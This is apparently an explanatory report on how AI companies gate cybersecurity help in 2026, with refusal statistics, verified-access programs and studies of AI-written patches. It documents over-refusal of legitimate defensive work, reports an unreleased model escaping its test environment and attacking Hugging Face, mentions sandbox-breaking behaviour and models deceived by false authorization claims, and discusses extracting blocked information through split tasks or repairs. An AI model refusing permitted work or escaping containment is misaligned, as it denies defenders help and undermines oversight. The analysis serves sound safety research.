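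OpenAI has kept this approach for its stronger models. GPT-6 Astra was the first to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's rules, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that ordinary users can have it review code for security but not create exploits. OpenAI planned to offer advanced cybersecurity work first to a group of testers and later to defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company also warned that the safeguards might flag legitimate work by mistake.

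Anthropic has a similar Cyber Verification Program. In September it gave approved users more permissive access to Opus 5, with Mythos 5.1 to follow. By November the company had expanded the program, and organizations could apply through it to use Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Google also restricts the most capable cyber configuration of Gemini 3.8 Flash to a separate access level, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

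Identity checks can supply some of the context that a request lacks, and they can make misuse riskier for the user because the provider knows whom to investigate. Asking users to state their purpose in the conversation is a much weaker check. The espionage group of 2025 told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization it can't verify.

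But verifying a user's identity doesn't establish who owns the code they submit. A verified security researcher may work on software that belongs to someone else, often for good reasons. Someone can also steal an honest user's credentials, as happened with the API keys in Anthropic's later collection of cases. Verification can also exclude legitimate defenders who have no employer to vouch for them or don't want to hand over identity documents.

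OpenAI also trained Astra so that the company can make it more cautious, across a broader range of dual-use requests, with users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Most users are unaffected and don't have to prove anything. But this can't protect against a first request from a new account, which may be all someone needs to learn about a flaw.

Anthropic also restricts how people can use the strong model. Its product Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1, scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review. Every company with a Claude Enterprise subscription can use it to find and repair flaws without getting open-ended access to the model. Because the product reports the flaws it finds, its safety depends partly on customers scanning code they have a right to examine.

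None of these programs stops refused information from leaking through ordinary repairs, because users can request a repair without verification. Identity checks mainly control access to work that remains blocked for unverified users, such as building exploits.

### The November releases and the pause

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, again as one model with two sets of safeguards. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as the previous version's. If both claims hold, the classifiers have become better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, and Anthropic has removed a large part of the safety margin without letting more dangerous requests through. With fewer requests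 blocked, the stronger model also answers more of them itself.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, in the same month.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Fable 5.2 had come out three weeks earlier. A pause limits leaks through permitted tasks in a way that a classifier can't, because the public can't use an unreleased model for any task, including code repair. It doesn't change what people can learn from Fable 5.2 or from other companies' models.

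## What blocking the permitted tasks costs defenders

A company could keep more refused information from leaking through code repairs by blocking more repairs. But most people who ask a model to fix code just want working code, so the extra blocking would mostly hurt them. Moussouris predicted in June that wider blocking would hurt defenders, and several studies and many complaints now give some idea of how much.

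### Requests from a defense competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems while professionals attack them. Everyone who sent a request had permission to do the work, so each refusal denied help to a legitimate defender. The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2%, and Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, 6.6%.

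The models most often refused some of the most important work. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (removing weak points before an attacker finds them), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment and 18.9% about incident response. They never refused to analyze logs, which are records of a system's activity.

Requests containing words that attackers also use, such as "exploit" or "payload", were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other requests. That is 2.72 times as often, but it doesn't prove that the words caused the refusals, because the comparison used existing requests, and those containing such words may also have asked for riskier help.

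The listed words were poor predictors of refusal. The researchers trained programs to predict which requests the models would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A program that used the meaning of the whole request scored 0.83, while one that used only the listed words and any claims of authorization scored 0.57. The models therefore seem to refuse requests that broadly resemble harmful ones, and requests for defensive work often do.

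Telling the model that the work was authorized didn't help. The model refused 21.8% of requests with a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team", meaning the defending side, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed these phrases, the rate fell to 13.7%. This is better evidence of the phrases' effect than the first comparison, because the tasks stayed the same.

These findings rest on small samples, though. The published percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained the listed words, about 130 claimed authorization, and about ten did both. Those ten or so requests had the highest refusal rate in the study, 50%.

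It's also unclear what a model should do with a claim of authorization. A model that believed every claim would help attackers who lie, as the espionage group of 2025 did. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) suggests that authorization should reach the model as a signal from the surrounding system, not just as text in a prompt. The verified-access programs at OpenAI and Anthropic do something similar.

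The study has other limits. It detected refusals by searching for typical phrases. The paper includes vague, unhelpful answers in the 12.2% total, but Campbell, one of its authors, writes in a summary that including them would raise the figure. All the requests came from defenders, so the study can't show how many attacks the same caution would have prevented.

The three models also date from 2024. The study measured refusals that the models wrote themselves, whereas separate classifiers produce many of Fable 5's blocks. Anthropic's finding about Mythos 5.1 suggests that newer models may even make the opposite error on authorization. So the study is good evidence that safety training can obstruct defenders, but its percentages don't apply to current products.

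### How often Fable 5 fell back

According to Anthropic, fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average fell back to a weaker model. Independent testers often saw much higher rates. The newsletter The Batch collected their June results in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

| Tester or test | Kind of task | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | A mixture of ten tests | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
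| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These rates don't contradict Anthropic's average, because most people rarely ask about biology or security. Suppose 4% of sessions are about security and the classifiers interrupt 80% of them, while they interrupt 1% of all other sessions. The average is then

0.04 × 80% + 0.96 × 1% ≈ 4.2%,

even though a security specialist could hardly use the model for work. These numbers are invented, but they show why an average across all users says little about the cost to defenders.

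Falling back to a weaker model hinders defenders less than a refusal does, if the weaker model can do the job. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 56% when each block counted as a failure. Opus 4.8 must therefore have answered most of the blocked questions correctly. But programmers using Fable 5 through Anthropic's API got no answer to a blocked request unless they had turned on the fallback.

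Blocking may reduce performance more on harder work. In Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards switched to Opus 4.8, sometimes midway. The two sets of tasks were different, so the switch may not explain the whole gap.

These tests all predate the new July 1 classifier and the later drop in blocked requests with Fable 5.2, so the rates may have changed.

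### A narrower biology filter

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it believed the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. On August 7, it announced a narrower filter in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) and reported that fallbacks on biology questions had fallen by about 85% in its tests.

To narrow the filter, Anthropic rewrote the rules for training the classifier, described harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for feedback and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could then help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so professional researchers and drug developers gained much less than students and patients.

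If people's questions stayed the same, the drop implies about 85 of every 100 earlier biology blocks stopped questions that Anthropic was willing to answer two months later. That is a large loss, but Anthropic had knowingly accepted it. The company says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months, which would also have kept it from people who never ask about biology.

Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research questions, but gave no figure for tasks split into harmless-looking parts. Those parts could easily include ordinary educational questions. Broad blocking stops them because it stops nearly everything. A more precise filter may therefore leak more information through split tasks, even if it makes fewer mistakes on single questions.

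### What practitioners say

Security professionals began complaining almost as soon as Fable 5 came out. Their accounts are anecdotal, and people who had no problems had little reason to speak up. Still, the accounts describe effects that refusal rates can't measure, such as delays and changes in which tools people use.

Matt Suiche, a security specialist, said in TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* that if you ask for secure code, it counts as security work and "you get downgraded". He thought the filter reacted to keywords, and he may be right. But users of the 2024 models could easily have thought the same, and the listed words predicted those models' refusals poorly.

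In InternetUA's Ukrainian report from July, *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), industry representatives complained that even verified users could get a full answer to a request one day and a refusal another. Chris Anley of the security company NCC Group explained that a suspected flaw may be impossible to reach in practice, and that it's very hard to confirm it is dangerous without trying to trigger it. Blocking proofs of concept can therefore leave defenders with a list of possible problems and no good way to decide which to fix first.

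Some professionals have moved part of their work to models they can run themselves. Chris Thompson, head of RemoteThreat, told the same outlet that the restrictions push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open-weight models such as the GLM family. Paolo Stagno of Crowdfense said his colleagues use local systems to look for flaws and build exploits, but the reason he gave was to keep the material inside the company. An undisclosed flaw can be worth millions of dollars, so Crowdfense might do this work locally even if no commercial model refused.

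Cisco Talos reports in *The safety penalty* that in July an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forkast reports that the commercial models Hugging Face then tried couldn't distinguish the attack from the investigation of it. The team switched to GLM 5.2, which it could run on its own machines. Cisco Talos, whose parent company sells security products, argues that every refusal during an incident sends an analyst back to slow manual work.

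Switching to an open-weight model has its own drawback, because these models have generally been less capable than the best commercial ones. But Lawfare notes that experts are getting better at using them to find flaws. A small organization without such experts would probably lose more from a refusal than Hugging Face did.

In the Amazon case in June, Fable 5 refused the review and allowed the repair. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes almost the reverse happening in November. Claude Code reviewed the programmer's own product and found a security problem that needed a one-line fix, then hit a safeguard while making the repair. If the account is accurate, the safeguard denied a defender help with the fix but would not have hindered an attacker, because Claude Code had already revealed the flaw.

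The programmer could have applied for verification, but objected to waiting several business days, handing over identity documents and giving up any exemption from data retention. A company might reasonably require all three before it unlocks exploit development, but they are a lot to ask of someone who wants to add one line to their own code.

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that wide access to strong models should favor defenders, because they outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before they release it. He expects attackers to avoid commercial models, where dedicated teams can monitor and block them, and wants companies to rely on that monitoring instead of broad restrictions.

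The argument about numbers is plausible, but attackers use commercial models too, as Anthropic's studies of banned accounts show. Better models would help defenders write fixes sooner but wouldn't install them, and defenders are already slow to install the fixes they have.

### How good the repairs are

Defenders lose less from a blocked repair if the repair would have been wrong. 1Password, which makes a password manager, tested AI-written repairs of six serious flaws in widely used software, including Linux and Chrome (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). The researchers chose flaws whose official fixes needed changes in several places and that were disclosed between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training.

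The models were ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both with the looser safeguards that verified users get. The researchers varied how much freedom each model had and what information it received, some of it deliberately wrong. With three setups, nine prompts and 20 attempts at each combination, this made

2 models × 6 flaws × 3 × 9 × 20 = 6,480 attempts.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) excludes 400 cases in which a model appeared to look up the official fix and gives the results for the rest.

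| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but also changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The 47% success rate in CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* is close to the first two rows combined, so it seems to include patches that, for instance, block an attack by rejecting valid input along with it. A maintainer might accept some of these in an emergency, but not as a finished repair.

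Carefully checked guidance raised the share of clean fixes only to 31%, and wrong guidance lowered it to 15%. Each attempt cost an average of $2.11 with ChatGPT and $2.81 with Opus. At a 26% success rate, that comes to roughly $9.50 per clean fix, but someone still has to work out which patches are clean.

Critics have raised several objections to the study. The two models graded their own and each other's patches, and flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) points out that these grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. Some grading errors made the models look better than they were. For the Linux flaw, 248 patches repeated a mistake from the first official fix, and the graders caught it in only 24. The study also has no human baseline, so it can't show whether programmers would have done better under the same conditions.

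The security company Trail of Bits published a reply in September. Its main objections, as Wheeler summarizes them in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, were that some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing, and that the models ran at default reasoning settings. Trail of Bits found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the task. It acknowledged that this figure greatly overstates the success rate, because stopping one attack doesn't repair the flaw. 1Password has since accepted that its constraints may have limited what the models could do.

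Neither side of this dispute is entirely independent. Hussain (2026) notes in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* that Trail of Bits is a partner of OpenAI and was the most recent employer of all three 1Password researchers.

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a university study with more careful checks, found a similar problem. It tested 11 AI agents on 213 repairs. The top three agents stopped the original crash in over 97% of tasks, but only about half of their patches also stopped related attacks and kept the program working as intended. The researchers chose flaws whose cause was away from where the program crashed, so the agents would probably do better on ordinary flaws.

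Coding agents are also getting better at repairing flaws. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* reports that they correctly patched about 71% of a fixed set of 63 flaws in early 2026, up from about 52% with a 2025 model.

Supervision may raise the quality further. In a project with OpenAI, Trail of Bits had its engineers direct the AI, sort its findings and work on fixes with the software's maintainers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) says that the first week covered 19 projects, including cURL and Python. This shows that experts find the models useful, but it isn't a controlled comparison with unsupervised models or unaided programmers. 1Password agrees that skilled engineers should oversee such repairs, so the dispute is mainly about how models perform without that oversight.

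In deciding what a filter should block, the difference between easy and hard repairs matters more than any average. Wheeler writes that AI can be especially good at fixes confined to one line or a few adjacent lines, once someone has told it what to fix. Blocking those fixes deprives defenders of the most dependable help and protects little, because weaker models can usually find such flaws as well. Blocking repairs of the hardest flaws deprives defenders of less dependable help, and the information it withholds from attackers may be much more valuable. The case for blocking is therefore strongest for the hardest flaws, but these are also where a classifier has the most trouble recognizing what it should block.

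### What an incomplete repair gives away

Many failed repairs probably still leak information that helps an attacker. A repair that leaves one way to exploit the flaw doesn't protect the defender, but it can hint at where the flaw is, which may be all an attacker needs. This is an inference that none of these patching studies tested.

Suppose a model tries to repair the 64-byte function but mistakenly rejects only names of 80 characters or more. The repair fails because names of 64 to 79 characters still overflow the space. But it still shows which function has the problem and that long names cause it. An attacker could find the exact limit by reading one more line of the original code.

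Many of the failures in 1Password's study appear to be of this kind. *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* (Underhill, 2026) reports that 49.3% of the patches left at least one way to reach the flaw, and that models often blocked the attack they had been shown but missed similar code elsewhere. Someone who reads such a patch could look for the places it missed. If a maintainer installs it and assumes the problem is solved, those places may stay vulnerable for a long time.

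But a bad repair can also mislead an attacker. Shen and colleagues describe a flaw in mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. The cause was in the part that translates programs, but Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, added a check in the part that runs them, where the crash occurred. An attacker who studied the patch would find the symptom, which might be enough to cause a crash but not to understand the flaw. Pu and colleagues' agent misunderstood some Linux flaws even when it had the correct fix, and a wrong fix would presumably confuse it more often.

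The models in both patching studies also had information about the flaw before they started. A model given only the code and a request to fix it might edit the wrong function, and the attacker would learn nothing useful. To measure the leak, researchers could give one agent the original code and failed repairs from models without such hints, give another agent only the code, and compare how often each triggers the flaw.
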